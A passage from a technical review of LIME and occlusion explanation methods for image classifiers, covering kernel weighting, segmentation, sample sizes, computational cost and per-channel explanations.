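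This advantage is not clear in tests on trained networks. He et al. scored KernelSHAP and LIME by deleting the pixels each method ranked highest or by pasting those pixels into other images. The two methods' scores never differed by more than three percentage points across three datasets and three such tests. Either the classifiers were much less strict than the detector, or the tests were too crude to distinguish the methods.

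### GLIME and the weighting kernel

*GLIME* traces LIME's instability to its weights. It gives the weight of a sample with s hidden regions as

$$\pi=e^{-s/\nu^2},$$

where ν is the bandwidth. At the default of 0.25, hiding a single region cuts the weight to about 10^−7, and hiding half of them cuts it to e^(−8d), which is about 10^−70 for 20 regions. The squared errors in LIME's regression then count for almost nothing next to the ridge penalty, so all the coefficients end up near zero and tiny accidents of sampling determine their order.

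*GLIME* addresses this by building the weights into the sampling. Its GLIME-Binomial variant shows each region with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/ν²)) and weights all samples equally. It has the same limit as LIME with the exponential weights above. The sufficient number of samples for LIME grows as $d^5\,2^{4d}e^{4/\nu^2}$ in the appendix and as $d^9\,2^{8d}e^{8/\nu^2}$ in the main text, while for GLIME-Binomial it grows as $d^5e^{4/\nu^2}$. *GLIME* concludes that its variant converges exponentially faster. Comparing these numbers cannot establish this, because both are only sufficient, but the conclusion is plausible for these weights because nearly all the weight in the limit belongs to images with at most one hidden region. With 35 regions, LIME's coin tosses produce such an image about once in a billion samples.

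LIME's default weights are different because its code measures how far a sample is from the original by cosine distance. These are the weights Garreau and Mardaoui analysed, and they are about 0.5 for a half-hidden image at any d. The appendix of *GLIME* states that its experiments used Euclidean distance instead, as recommended for images. SLDS LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood* traces that recommendation to LIME's original authors, so the code's default differs from the 2016 paper. LIME's code also takes the square root of the exponential, which makes the Euclidean weights less extreme than those from the formula in *GLIME*, though still negligible. The three versions compare as follows for an image divided into 50 regions.

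| Regions hidden, of 50 | Cosine distance (code default) | Euclidean distance in LIME's code | Formula in *GLIME* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 3 × 10^−4 | 10^−7 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 2 × 10^−35 | 3 × 10^−70 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 10^−87 | 2 × 10^−174 |

The measured instability therefore applies to the Euclidean setting. On 100 ImageNet photographs, *GLIME* compared the 20 top-ranked regions across ten random seeds, using the Jaccard index (the number of regions two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either). LIME scored only about 0.4 with more than 2,000 samples, so with these weights it was apparently ranking the regions almost at random. Garreau and Mardaoui's average of 60 regions at 299 × 299 pixels corresponds to about 35 at the 224 × 224 pixels used here, and two random choices of 20 regions out of 35 would also score about 0.4.

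GLIME-Binomial and a second variant, GLIME-Gauss, gave stable results with 200 to 400 samples. For GLIME-Binomial at the default bandwidth, this stability means little, because its formula gives each region only about a 1 in 9 million chance of being hidden in any one sample. A run with 1,024 samples of a 35-region image would almost always contain only copies of the intact image, which provide no information about any region. The results at other bandwidths are more useful.

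| Bandwidth ν | Chance that a region is hidden | Top-20 index, 128 samples | Top-20 index, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00001% | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.596 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.533 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.493 | 0.661 |

The last row is nearly the same procedure as LIME with its default cosine weights, because both hide each region with a probability of about one half and weight the samples almost equally. It suggests that default LIME would score about 0.66 with 1,000 samples, which means that two runs would share about 16 of their top 20 regions. This is well above chance, but the ranking is still far from stable. *GLIME* is right that LIME is noisy at ordinary sample sizes and that samples closer to the original image can reduce the noise. In the table, the ranking is more repeatable at the same sample size when LIME hides 2% of the regions than when it hides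 half. However, the paper's claim that vanishing weights cause the noise does not hold for the default setting.

GLIME-Gauss is stable because it adds random noise to the image instead of hiding regions. Its stability scores were between 0.87 and 0.92 at every bandwidth and sample size in the comparison. But it measures how the model's score responds to small changes in the pixels, so its explanation can differ from LIME's even with unlimited samples.

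Other LIME packages use different default settings. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around LIME, uses a bandwidth of 25 and 5,000 samples. Cosine distance never exceeds 1 here, so at that bandwidth all samples get almost equal weight. DEEL's Xplique library uses Euclidean distance, a bandwidth of 45 and 150 samples by default. DEEL advises users to adapt the bandwidth to the input size, because otherwise all the weights may fall close to zero. With such a kernel, image size can affect LIME even if the number of regions stays the same. All else being equal, the Euclidean distance between pixel arrays grows with the square root of H × W × C, so it is seven times larger for a 224 × 224 colour image than for a 32 × 32 one. Comparing LIME results from different packages therefore requires checking the distance and bandwidth first.

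### More regions: finer detail or more noise

Experiments that varied the number of regions seem to give conflicting results about whether more is better. He et al. ran LIME with different settings on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Faithfulness rose with both the number of regions and the number of samples, but improved very little beyond 70 regions or 500 samples. They recommend those values as a compromise between faithfulness and computing time.

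The recommendation of 70 regions may partly reflect the tests used. Two of the three tests used a 4 × 4-pixel white square that the network had learned to associate with a particular class, and checked how much of the square LIME marked as important. Dividing a 32 × 32 image into 70 regions gives about 15 pixels per region, close to the square's 16. Larger regions could not isolate the square, and smaller ones would only have split it up. The recommendation is therefore unlikely to apply to larger images. In the study's 224 × 224 images, the square was 8 × 8 pixels, and it would take 784 regions of that size to cover the image.

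Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, got a less favourable result for high region counts. They divided images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two greyscale datasets into grids of equal squares, hid squares behind grey patches, and ran LIME five times on each image. As the number of squares increased, three of their measures changed as follows:

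- **Local fidelity** improved. This is the average agreement between the surrogate and the classifier on the perturbed images.
- **Prescriptivity** got worse. To measure it, they removed the squares with the largest positive coefficients until the surrogate predicted a different class, and then checked whether the classifier's output on that image matched the surrogate's.
- **Stability** across the five runs got worse. (They call it robustness.)

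Sevillano-García and colleagues point out that the improvement in local fidelity comes partly from how they sampled. Their version of LIME drew the number of hidden squares from an exponential distribution, rather than tossing a coin for each square, and the distribution's mean was the same for every grid size. At their widest setting it hid seven or eight squares on average, which is nearly half of a 16-square grid but only 12% of a 64-square one. Finer grids therefore produced perturbed images closer to the original, where a linear surrogate can fit the model more easily. Prescriptivity doesn't benefit from this closeness, because it tests the surrogate on an image that has changed enough to alter the predicted class.

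These findings are compatible if more regions make an explanation more detailed but its coefficients harder to estimate. Suppose the classifier relies on an object with a simple outline. The regions that straddle the outline mix object with background, and their total area shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so going from 50 to 200 regions halves it. If an effect is spread over many regions, the same increase cuts its coefficients to a quarter of their size, while their standard error barely changes. The first few dozen regions help because very coarse regions cannot separate the object from its surroundings. Beyond some number of regions, the loss of precision outweighs the sharper outline, and that number is higher when n is larger. It also depends on the size of whatever the classifier relies on and on how strongly the regions interact, so no single number is right for all images.

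Sevillano-García and colleagues also compared LIME with KernelSHAP, using 64 squares and 800 forward passes. KernelSHAP was more stable from run to run, but its prescriptivity was lower than LIME's, much lower in one of its two versions and slightly lower in the other. They concluded that KernelSHAP concentrated too much on images close to the original.

### How many samples, and which ones

*The Generalizability of Explanations* (Tan, 2023) varied the number of samples while keeping 50 regions on MNIST digits. To evaluate LIME's explanations, Tan trained a second network to predict them from the digit alone, which the network cannot learn to do if they are mostly sampling noise. The score combines how well the network learned the explanations with how clearly its predictions differed between digits.

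| Samples (n) | Overall score | Overlap of the top quarter of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.031 | 27% |
| 30 | 0.296 | 45% |
| 50 | 0.429 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.498 | 58% |
| 500 | 0.536 | 64% |

Random explanations would overlap by 25%, so ten samples were practically useless. This is consistent with the regression having 51 terms, which 50 or fewer samples can't determine uniquely without the ridge penalty. Most of the gain came by 100 samples. The size of the further gain from 100 to 500 samples is uncertain, because Tan scored LIME with 100 samples at 0.479 in another comparison instead of 0.498, a difference half as large as that gain. KernelSHAP also scored 0.479 in that comparison. The test is better evidence about noise than about faithfulness, because it measures whether explanations follow a pattern that a network can learn, and consistently wrong explanations could do that too.

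A user can apply a stopping rule instead of fixing n in advance. S-LIME, one of the earlier remedies described in *GLIME*, uses hypothesis tests to determine how many samples a stable explanation needs. This improves stability but takes substantially more computing time. A stopping rule suits the wide differences between images that Slack and colleagues found, but one based on stability could accept the strict detector's all-zero explanations after the first few hundred samples.

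LIME can also choose the combinations of hidden regions deliberately. *Green LIME* (2025) does this for tabular data, using the statistical theory of experimental design. However, if the surrogate's errors behave like independent noise, no set of n samples can bring a coefficient's variance below 4σ²/n, and coin tosses already achieve about 4σ²/(n − d − 1). With 1,000 samples, a perfectly balanced design would therefore reduce the variance by 5% at 50 regions and by 20% at 200. With only 100 samples and 50 regions, it would halve the variance. Deliberate design therefore helps mainly when forward passes take so much compute that n is not much larger than d.

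With a fixed design, the classifier's interactions between regions still distort the coefficients, but in the same way on every run, so rerunning LIME with another seed would no longer reveal the distortion.

### Regions that match objects

Better segmentation can reduce the error without extra samples. If one region covers exactly the strict detector's object, the score depends on that region alone, and LIME gives it a coefficient of 1 with no sampling error.

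In DSEG-LIME, Knab, Marton and Bartelt replaced quickshift with a large pretrained segmentation model that outlines objects and their parts. The user can choose how finely to divide the objects, so a dog might be one region or separate regions for the head, body and legs. Quickshift could split the same dog into a dozen patches of fur.

Whether a segmentation model helps depends on what the classifier relies on. The segments are drawn without any information from the classifier, so even outlines that look right to a person may not match the evidence behind the prediction. If a network recognises wolves by snow, a segment for the background will reveal this. If it relies on a small watermark in a corner of the sky and the sky is a single segment, LIME will attribute the prediction to the whole sky, and more samples won't locate the watermark within it.

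Segmentation can also vary between runs, because quickshift uses a random seed. *GLIME* fixed that seed so that every run divided an image the same way, which isolates the sampling error. A user who does not fix it may get different regions as well as different coefficients, so explanations can vary more between runs than the published stability scores indicate.

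## What occlusion measures and how its cost grows with image size

Occlusion replaces LIME's random samples with a fixed list of images, each with one patch hidden. This removes the sampling error. However, the list grows with image size, and hiding one patch at a time can miss evidence that appears in more than one place.

### The score of one window

The occlusion score of a window p is the drop in the target score f when the fill value replaces the pixels under p:

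$$\varphi_p=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus p}),$$

where x is the image and $x_{\setminus p}$ is the altered copy. A negative score means that hiding the window raised the target score. With a fixed fill value, extra passes at the same window positions would not change the scores.

He and colleagues attribute occlusion's high faithfulness to the window's coverage of the whole input. Occlusion hides every patch in turn, whereas LIME may never sample the few combinations of regions that would reveal an object. Coverage is complete only if the stride is no longer than the window and the last window in each row and column reaches the edge of the image.

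Coverage and the lack of sampling error make occlusion exact, but only as a measure of how much the target score falls when a particular fill replaces a particular patch and everything else stays visible. Sarpong and Commey describe this as the patch's contribution to the full image, which ignores its contribution to every other combination of features. They add that it is an unbiased estimate of the patch's Shapley value if the features inside the patch are independent of those outside. Statistical independence isn't enough, because the classifier must also treat the patch separately from the rest of the image. Faithfulness is a broader question about what the model relied on, and the answer can differ completely from the occlusion result.

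### How many forward passes occlusion needs

A window of side w that moves s pixels at a time has

$$N=\left(\frac{H-w}{s}+1\right)\left(\frac{W-w}{s}+1\right)$$

positions on an image of H × W pixels, with each fraction rounded down. The count leaves out the single pass for the intact image. The number of channels does not appear, because the window normally hides all of them at once.

With w = 4 and s = 2, occlusion needs 15 × 15 = 225 passes for a 32 × 32 image and 111 × 111 = 12,321 for a 224 × 224 image. LIME uses 1,000 passes by default for either image, so occlusion needs fewer passes than LIME on the small image and about twelve times as many on the large one.

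Each pass also takes longer on a larger image. Most of the computation in a convolutional network is in its convolution layers. *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations* (Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou, 2019) gives the computation for such a layer as the size of its filters times the size of its output. For a given network, the output grows with the number of pixels. The large image has 49 times as many pixels and needs 55 times as many passes, so the total computation rises about 2,700-fold. With a fixed window and stride, doubling the side of an image multiplies the computation by about 16.

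Scaling the window and stride with the image keeps the number of passes constant. With w = 28 and s = 14, the large image again needs 225 passes. Each window then covers 784 pixels instead of 16, so the map is as coarse relative to the whole image as the small image's map. This loses little if the image is an enlarged thumbnail, because the extra pixels add no detail, but in a sharp photograph occlusion can no longer locate small features precisely.

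A three-dimensional input, such as a medical scan, adds a third factor of the same form, (D − w)/s + 1, where D is the depth. Doubling the side of a cubic input multiplies the computation by about 64. The last column below assumes that the computation per pass is proportional to the number of pixels (or voxels in three dimensions).

| Input | Window side | Stride | Passes | Total work (first row = 1) |
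|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 4 | 2 | 225 | 1 |
| 224 × 224 | 4 | 2 | 12,321 | 2,700 |
| 224 × 224 | 28 | 14 | 225 | 49 |
| 32 × 32 × 32 | 4 | 2 | 3,375 | 480 |
| 224 × 224 × 224 | 4 | 2 | 1,367,631 | 67 million |
| 224 × 224 × 224 | 28 | 14 | 3,375 | 165,000 |

Nakandala and colleagues cite an experiment that needed 500,000 passes for a single image and took an hour on a GPU. At that rate, 12,321 passes would take about a minute and a half, which is tolerable for one photograph but not for a dataset of thousands. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025) describes a system that detects prostate cancer in microscope slides and uses occlusion to explain its output. The explanations were comprehensible and faithful, but explaining one slide, which the system processes as many separate tiles, took 30 to 90 minutes. The paper therefore looks for a faster replacement among methods that use the network's internal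 values.

He et al. left occlusion out of their Android malware detection experiment because it took too long. The model's input was an app's bytecode, a sequence of up to 150,000 elements. They did run occlusion on Tiny ImageNet images, which have almost the same number of input values (150,528). Images need fewer passes because each window hides all three channels at once, and a stride of two skips three quarters of the positions in an image but only half of those in a sequence. At that stride, a sequence of 150,000 elements would need about 75,000 passes, six times as many as an image.

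LIME stayed in the malware comparison, although it did worse there than the gradient-based methods. The evidence that occlusion remains faithful on complex data therefore comes only from data on which it was practical for He and colleagues to run it.

### When either region is enough, and when all are needed

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 if region A or region B is visible, and 0 if both are hidden. Hiding either region alone from the intact image leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both an importance of 0, even though the prediction depends only on them. LIME also includes samples with both regions hidden. The average score is 0.75 over all four combinations and 1 over those where A is visible, and likewise for B, so the wide-kernel formula gives each region a coefficient of 2 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.5.

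Suppose the classifier, like the strict detector described earlier, outputs 1 if all q regions of an object are visible and 0 otherwise. Hiding any one of them lowers the output by 1, so occlusion gives each region a score of 1, while LIME gives it 1/2^(q−1). If the object covers 20 of 200 regions, hiding each region in turn finds all 20 with 201 passes and no error, while LIME would need about 9.4 million samples.

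| What the classifier needs | Occlusion score of each relevant region | LIME coefficient with a wide kernel |
|---|---|---|
| either of two regions | 0 | 0.5 |
| both of two regions | 1 | 0.5 |
| any one of q regions (q ≥ 2) | 0 | 1/2^(q−1) |
| all q regions | 1 | 1/2^(q−1) |

LIME gives two regions the same coefficients whether the classifier needs both or either one is enough, so its explanation cannot show which is true. Occlusion scores differ between the two cases, but when either region is enough, both get the same score as irrelevant background.

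A general formula explains these numbers. Any function of visible and hidden regions is a sum of terms

$$f(z)=\sum_{S}a_S\prod_{j\in S}z_j ,$$

in which $z_j$ is 1 if region j is visible and 0 if it is hidden, S runs over all sets of regions, and $a_S$ is the effect that appears only when every region in S is visible. Hiding region j removes every term that contains it. Averaging over LIME's coin tosses weakens each term by a factor of two for every other region in it, because that region is hidden half of the time:

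$$\text{occlusion}_j=\sum_{S\ni j}a_S,\qquad \text{LIME}_j=\sum_{S\ni j}\frac{a_S}{2^{|S|-1}} .$$

The either-or classifier is $z_A+z_B-z_Az_B$. Occlusion gives A a score of 1 − 1 = 0, and LIME gives it 1 − ½ = ½. If no regions interact, every term involves only one region and the two methods agree.

The classifier in the earlier example relies on region B when A is visible and on C when A is hidden. Occlusion avoids LIME's mistake of crediting C, but both methods give A a score of 0.

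If a window covers several pixels, its score includes every term that involves at least one of them. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves a similar result for ordinary pixel values and shows that each pixel in the window is assigned the effect of the whole window. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) objects that a pixel can then get credit for an interaction that doesn't involve it. This is one reason occlusion maps look blurred, as in the toy image.

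Hiding windows in pairs would reveal that the either-or classifier relies on A and B, because hiding both lowers the score to 0. But 225 windows form 25,200 pairs, and 12,321 windows form about 76 million.

A test on photographs suggests that hiding one region at a time misses a good deal. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) divided 1,000 ImageNet photographs into about 49 regions each and explained the predictions of three networks. To score an explanation, they covered the image step by step, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important, and measured how much higher the predicted probability was in the first case. A larger difference means a better explanation.

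| How the images were made | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| one region hidden at a time | up to 50 | 13.3 |
| random masks, LIME regression | 50 | 6.8 |
| random masks, LIME regression | 400 | 24.1 |
| random masks, LIME regression | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.8 |

At 50 passes, LIME has about as many unknown coefficients as samples, so its estimates are mostly noise. At 400 passes, it does much better than occlusion, which hides one region at a time and can't use the extra passes unless the regions are made smaller. However, the scoring method favours LIME because it hides many regions at once, as LIME's own samples do. Occlusion's scores are exact for removing a single region, but they aren't designed to predict the effect of removing half the image.

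The shape of the regions also matters. Pihlgren and Främling averaged the results of hiding one region and of showing only one. Superpixels scored 15.7 on this average, compared with about 11.6 for a grid of squares. Ordinary occlusion is therefore at a disadvantage because its square window cuts across objects.

### Small windows on large images

An occlusion window that works on a small image may have no effect on a large one, because the large image is more redundant. When the window hides one small patch of a feature, the classifier can still use the other patches. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog by its eye as long as at least half of the eye is visible. In a 32 × 32 image the eye is 4 × 4 pixels, and a 4 × 4 window can hide it completely. In a sharp 224 × 224 photograph of the same dog, the eye is 28 × 28 pixels. A 4 × 4 window hides only 2% of it, so the score never changes and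 the map is blank. The window must be at least 20 × 20 pixels to hide more than half of the eye.

*SAM* (2020) found this pattern in real networks, where maps tended to be blank when the patch was much smaller than the object. Larger patches made the highlighted area too large. For a 19 × 19-pixel tennis ball on a black image of 224 × 224 pixels, the highlighted area grew with the patch because a larger patch overlaps the ball from more positions. If the patch moves one pixel at a time, a 29 × 29-pixel patch can overlap a 19 × 19-pixel square from 2,209 positions, and a 53 × 53-pixel patch from 5,041.

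*SAM* also compared maps made with 29-pixel patches to those made with patches of 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels. Occlusion was more sensitive to its patch size than SmoothGrad and Meaningful Perturbation, two other explanation methods, were to their own settings. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports an example in which occlusion focused on the main subject only with bigger patches.

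A larger image does not always need a larger window. If the classifier relies on a watermark four pixels wide, a 4 × 4 window locates it at any image size, while a 28 × 28 window finds it but blurs its position. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) point out in *Believe The HiPe* that nobody knows in advance how large the important features are.

One solution is to run several window sizes. On a 224 × 224 image, with the stride set to half the window's side, windows with sides of 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels need 12,321, 3,025, 729 and 169 passes. Running all four takes only about a third more passes than running the smallest alone. Maps from the larger windows show effects that small windows miss, and the map from the smallest helps to locate the effects that small windows can detect. However, moving a single window of any size across the image would not reveal that either of two distant objects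 is enough for the prediction.

### The choice of fill value

The occlusion score combines the effect of removing a patch's content with the effect of whatever replaces it. A grey square on a photograph adds four straight edges and a flat surface, which the network may treat as evidence for another class. The fill can also have too little effect because, as with LIME, replacing a white region with its own mean colour leaves the image unchanged.

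Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative, Prediction Difference Analysis, which averages over plausible contents for the patch, given the rest of the image. The altered images look more natural, but the method needs a model of those plausible contents. It also needs several passes at each window position and reintroduces random sampling error. With ten random fills per window, the 12,321 passes become 123,210.

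A plausible fill also changes what the score measures, from the effect of removing the patch, which a black fill measures, to the effect of not knowing what was in it. If a patch shows part of a striped shirt, the surrounding stripes largely determine what belongs there, so the filled-in version looks much like the original and the patch gets a low score. A black fill would give the same patch a higher score if the classifier relied on an unbroken pattern. Both scores are correct because they measure different effects.

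The measured differences between simple fills are small on average. Cooper and colleagues tried several in their own variant of occlusion and checked whether the highest point on each map fell on the labelled object. Filling the hidden region with its mean colour did about 1% better than using either a constant or a blurred fill. Softening the region's edges did slightly worse, which counts against the idea that sharp edges are a serious problem. But the fill may still decide the result on some images, as it does in the toy example.

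### Sensitivity to noise

Occlusion maps can change a great deal when the image changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, added Gaussian noise to an MNIST digit three times. The classifier's probability for the predicted digit barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably, especially those from LIME and occlusion.

For each of 100 MNIST digits, they then searched for the small change that moved the explanation most relative to the change in the pixels. All the methods they tested were significantly affected, LIME most of all. The search took too much computation to repeat across a whole set of 224 × 224 photographs, so the experiment does not show whether larger images make the problem better or worse.

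Random sampling may have contributed to the changes in LIME's explanations, but it cannot explain those in the occlusion maps. Each occlusion score is a difference between two outputs. When a classifier is very confident, most of these differences are close to zero, and noise too weak to affect the prediction can still change their ranking. If the display stretches the map to fill the colour scale, differences of a thousandth may look as important as differences of a half.

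An occlusion map that changes when noise is added to the image may still be accurate each time, because each map describes a different image. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this issue themselves. Someone debugging a model may want the explanation to include its reactions to background noise, whereas someone who wants to understand the general reason for a prediction would want to leave them out.

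Later results depend heavily on the classifier. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues ran occlusion on 224 × 224 images with a 10 × 10 window and a stride of 10, and measured the largest change in the map under small perturbations. Their supplementary results for ImageNet give 0.000 for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but 0.467 and 0.494 for the transformer networks ViT and CLIP. The zero is suspicious, since even weak noise normally changes a network's output a little. On one set of CT scans, the value for ResNet-50 was 0.898. Image size cannot explain this range, because all the images were the same size.

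### Faster occlusion

The images that occlusion produces are nearly identical, so most of the computation is repeated. Krypton, a tool by Nakandala and colleagues, reduces this repetition. It runs the model on the intact image once, stores the output of every layer, and then recalculates only the values that the patch can affect. In a layer with 3 × 3 filters and a stride of one, a 16-pixel patch affects an area 18 pixels wide. The affected area grows with each layer and may eventually cover the whole output, so the saving is largest in the early layers.

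This method gives the same map as ordinary occlusion. Krypton can also produce an approximate map using two shortcuts. It stops the affected area from growing beyond a set fraction of each layer, and it scans the image with a long stride before returning with a short one to the most sensitive regions. If the long stride is $s_1$, the short one $s_2$, and the fraction of the image that gets a second scan r, the two-stage scan reduces the number of passes by a factor of

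$$\frac{s_1^2}{s_2^2+r\,s_1^2}.$$

That factor is 3.2 when the first scan uses a stride of 16 and the second uses a stride of 4 on a quarter of the image. A longer first stride cannot raise it above 1/r, which is 4 here.

The speed-ups below are relative to ordinary occlusion run in batches, and were measured on ImageNet photographs with a 16-pixel window and a final stride of 4.

| Network | Exact map, CPU | Exact map, GPU | Approximate map, CPU | Approximate map, GPU |
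|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 5.4× | 3.9× | 19.9× | 11.2× |
| ResNet18 | 2.1× | 1.6× | 8.5× | 4.4× |
| Inception3 | 1.5× | 0.7× | 4.7× | 2.6× |

For Inception3 on a GPU, the exact method was slower than ordinary occlusion. The largest speedups for approximate maps were on retinal scans, 34.5× on a CPU and 16× on a GPU, because the user could assume that only a tenth of the image needed a second pass.

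Nakandala and colleagues chose the limit on the affected area to reach a structural similarity of 0.9 with the exact map that full occlusion would produce, where 1 means identical. In their tests, the similarity exceeded this target in 80% of cases and never fell as much as 0.1 below it. These figures cover only the loss from limiting the affected area. The two-stage scan also leaves most of the map at low resolution, and it may overlook a region smaller than the window. Because similarity is measured against the full occlusion map, a good approximation also misses what full occlusion misses.

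Krypton needs access to the network's layers, so it loses one of occlusion's main advantages, which is needing only the model's inputs and outputs. It also relies on a change at one position affecting only nearby positions in the next layer. In a vision transformer, attention connects distant parts of the image from the first layer, so Krypton can reuse much less computation.

Cooper and colleagues' method, HiPe, treats the classifier as a black box. On a 224 × 224 image it starts with 49 overlapping windows, each 56 pixels wide. It keeps the regions whose scores lie in the upper half of the range found so far, covers them with windows half as wide, and repeats. If a single small feature matters, the number of forward passes grows roughly with the logarithm of the image's side, because each halving adds only a few windows. HiPe saves little computation when most of the image matters.

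HiPe took about 0.95 seconds per image, against 24 to 26 seconds for RISE, a method that averages the classifier's scores over 8,000 random masks. The highest point of HiPe's map fell on the labelled object in 54.6% of cases on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, compared with 55.6% for RISE. On the VOC collection, HiPe scored 85.6% and RISE 88.9%. HiPe was slightly worse than RISE when pixels were deleted in order of importance and slightly better when they were added back in that order. Cooper and colleagues did not compare HiPe with a full sliding window in these tests, so how much accuracy it loses relative to ordinary occlusion is unknown.

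HiPe can lose information in at least two ways. It does not scan a region more finely if hiding that region lowers the score by 0.2 while hiding another lowers it by 0.6. It also hides only one area at a time, so it misses joint effects, as ordinary occlusion does. In Cooper and colleagues' kitchen example, hiding the microwave and the oven together changes the prediction by more than the sum of their separate effects. However, HiPe's wide initial windows hide whole objects, so it is less likely to miss a feature just because the small patches within that feature are redundant.

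*Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) avoids repeated passes almost entirely. Video has time as a third dimension, so full occlusion is especially slow. The method runs the network forwards once and backwards once to get the gradient, which measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each input value. It then estimates every occluded score as

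$$f(x_{\setminus p})\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot(x_{\setminus p}-x).$$

The number of passes no longer depends on the number of windows. The approximation assumes that hiding a region changes the input only slightly, which the paper justifies by the region's small size. But even a small window can change pixels from white to black, and a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. For example, darkening the dog's eye slightly might not affect the score, even if hiding it completely would lower the score to zero. The gradient would then give the eye no importance, and the output would not show that full occlusion would give a different result.

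## How the number of channels matters

The number of channels C normally doesn't affect how many coefficients LIME fits or how many passes occlusion needs, because both methods hide a patch in every channel at once. With 70 regions and 225 windows, a greyscale image and a colour image both need 70 LIME coefficients and 225 occlusion passes. In a convolutional network, extra channels add a little computation to each forward pass because they enlarge the first layer, but the later layers stay the same size.

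Hiding all channels together is a convention, but some software lets the user hide them separately. In Captum, a library of explanation methods, the user sets the occlusion window's depth in channels as well as its height and width. PyTorch's tutorial *Model Interpretability using Captum* uses a 3 × 45 × 45 window that moves 9 pixels at a time, hiding red, green and blue together. This takes 441 passes on a 224 × 224 photograph. A window one channel deep, moved one channel at a time, would take 1,323.

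Older versions of the medical imaging library MONAI hid one channel at a time by default and moved the occlusion window one pixel at a time, so they ran one prediction per channel for every pixel. MONAI deprecated the per-channel option in version 1.0, and in the current version the window always spans all channels. Occlusion maps from old and new versions can therefore measure different things, even for the same model and image.

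### What colour changes

Colour can still affect the explanations through the fill value. LIME's default fill is the mean of each channel over the region, so a plain red region stays red when LIME hides it. If a classifier recognises tomatoes by their colour, hiding a tomato this way may barely change the score. MONAI's mean fills average over all channels together, which turns the same red region grey. With 13 satellite bands, LIME's default fill keeps the average value of every band in a field, and a crop classifier may rely mostly on those averages.

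The number of channels can also change the segmentation. Garreau and Mardaoui describe quickshift as treating each pixel as a point in five dimensions, three for colour and two for position. In a greyscale image, pixels differ only in brightness and position, so a berry and a leaf of equal brightness may form one region, whereas in colour they would probably form two. The Python image-processing library scikit-image has a setting for how much colour counts relative to position.

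By default, quickshift first converts the image to another colour space, and this conversion works only on red, green and blue. With 13 bands, a user has to choose three of them for the segmentation or turn the conversion off. Choosing three misses any boundary that appears only in the other ten. If the conversion is off and two pixels differ by a similar amount in every band, the colour distance between them is about twice as large with 13 bands as with three. Quickshift would then tend to make more regions unless the user adjusted its settings.

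A fill also has to be plausible in every channel. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* that zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image and that near-infrared bands always record some radiation. In one of their examples, covering part of a satellite image with a black rectangle raised the probability of "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. That image had only three channels, so the example shows that black can be a misleading fill, but not that the problem gets worse with more channels.

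Finally, hiding all channels together can't show how the model uses colour. Suppose a linear classifier adds half of the red value to its score and subtracts half of the green value. A yellow region with red and green values of 1 adds nothing to the score, so replacing it with black changes nothing, and LIME and occlusion both give it zero. Hiding the channels separately would give +0.5 for red and −0.5 for green.

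### Explaining each channel separately

Doctors often want to know which channel mattered to a classifier's prediction. A brain MRI usually includes several sequences, which are scans of the same anatomy that show different tissue properties, and a classifier can take each sequence as a channel. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) cites a neurosurgeon who said that 90% of the time spent reading such scans went on a single sequence.

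If LIME and occlusion hide each channel separately, LIME has to fit C × d coefficients instead of d, one for each region in each channel, and occlusion needs C times as many passes. The table starts from 70 regions for LIME and 225 windows for occlusion. Its two sample columns show how many samples LIME would need to match the signal-to-noise ratio that 1,000 samples give when the channels are hidden together. These numbers come from the variance formula derived earlier and assume that σ, the misfit of the linear surrogate, stays the same.

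| Input | Channels hidden | LIME coefficients | Samples if one channel carries the effect | Samples if all channels share it equally | Occlusion passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | together | 70 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 225 |
| colour photograph (C = 3) | separately | 210 | 1,140 | 8,600 | 675 |
| four-sequence MRI slice (C = 4) | separately | 280 | 1,210 | 15,100 | 900 |
| 13-band satellite image (C = 13) | separately | 910 | 1,840 | 158,000 | 2,925 |

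For three or four channels, LIME's default of 1,000 samples is nearly enough if the prediction depends on only one channel. For 13 bands it is a poor choice either way, because the regression has 911 terms including the intercept, and the standard error is more than three times as large as with 70 regions. Occlusion's scores remain exact, but larger images need many passes. A 224 × 224 image has 12,321 windows, or 160,173 if each of 13 bands is occluded separately.

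Hiding channels separately may change the misfit σ, because it exposes interactions between them. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a certain region is white, meaning bright in red, green and blue, and 0 otherwise. If a single switch replaces all three channels with black, the output depends only on that switch, and LIME gives the region a coefficient of 1 with no sampling error. With a separate switch for each channel, the classifier becomes the strict detector from earlier with q = 3. Each channel gets a coefficient of 0.25, and σ rises from 0 to 0.25.

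One way to reduce the number of passes is to hide each channel over the whole image and, separately, hide each region in all channels at once. For 13 bands and 225 windows, occlusion then needs 238 passes instead of 2,925. The result shows which bands and which places mattered, but not which band mattered in which place.

### Correlated channels

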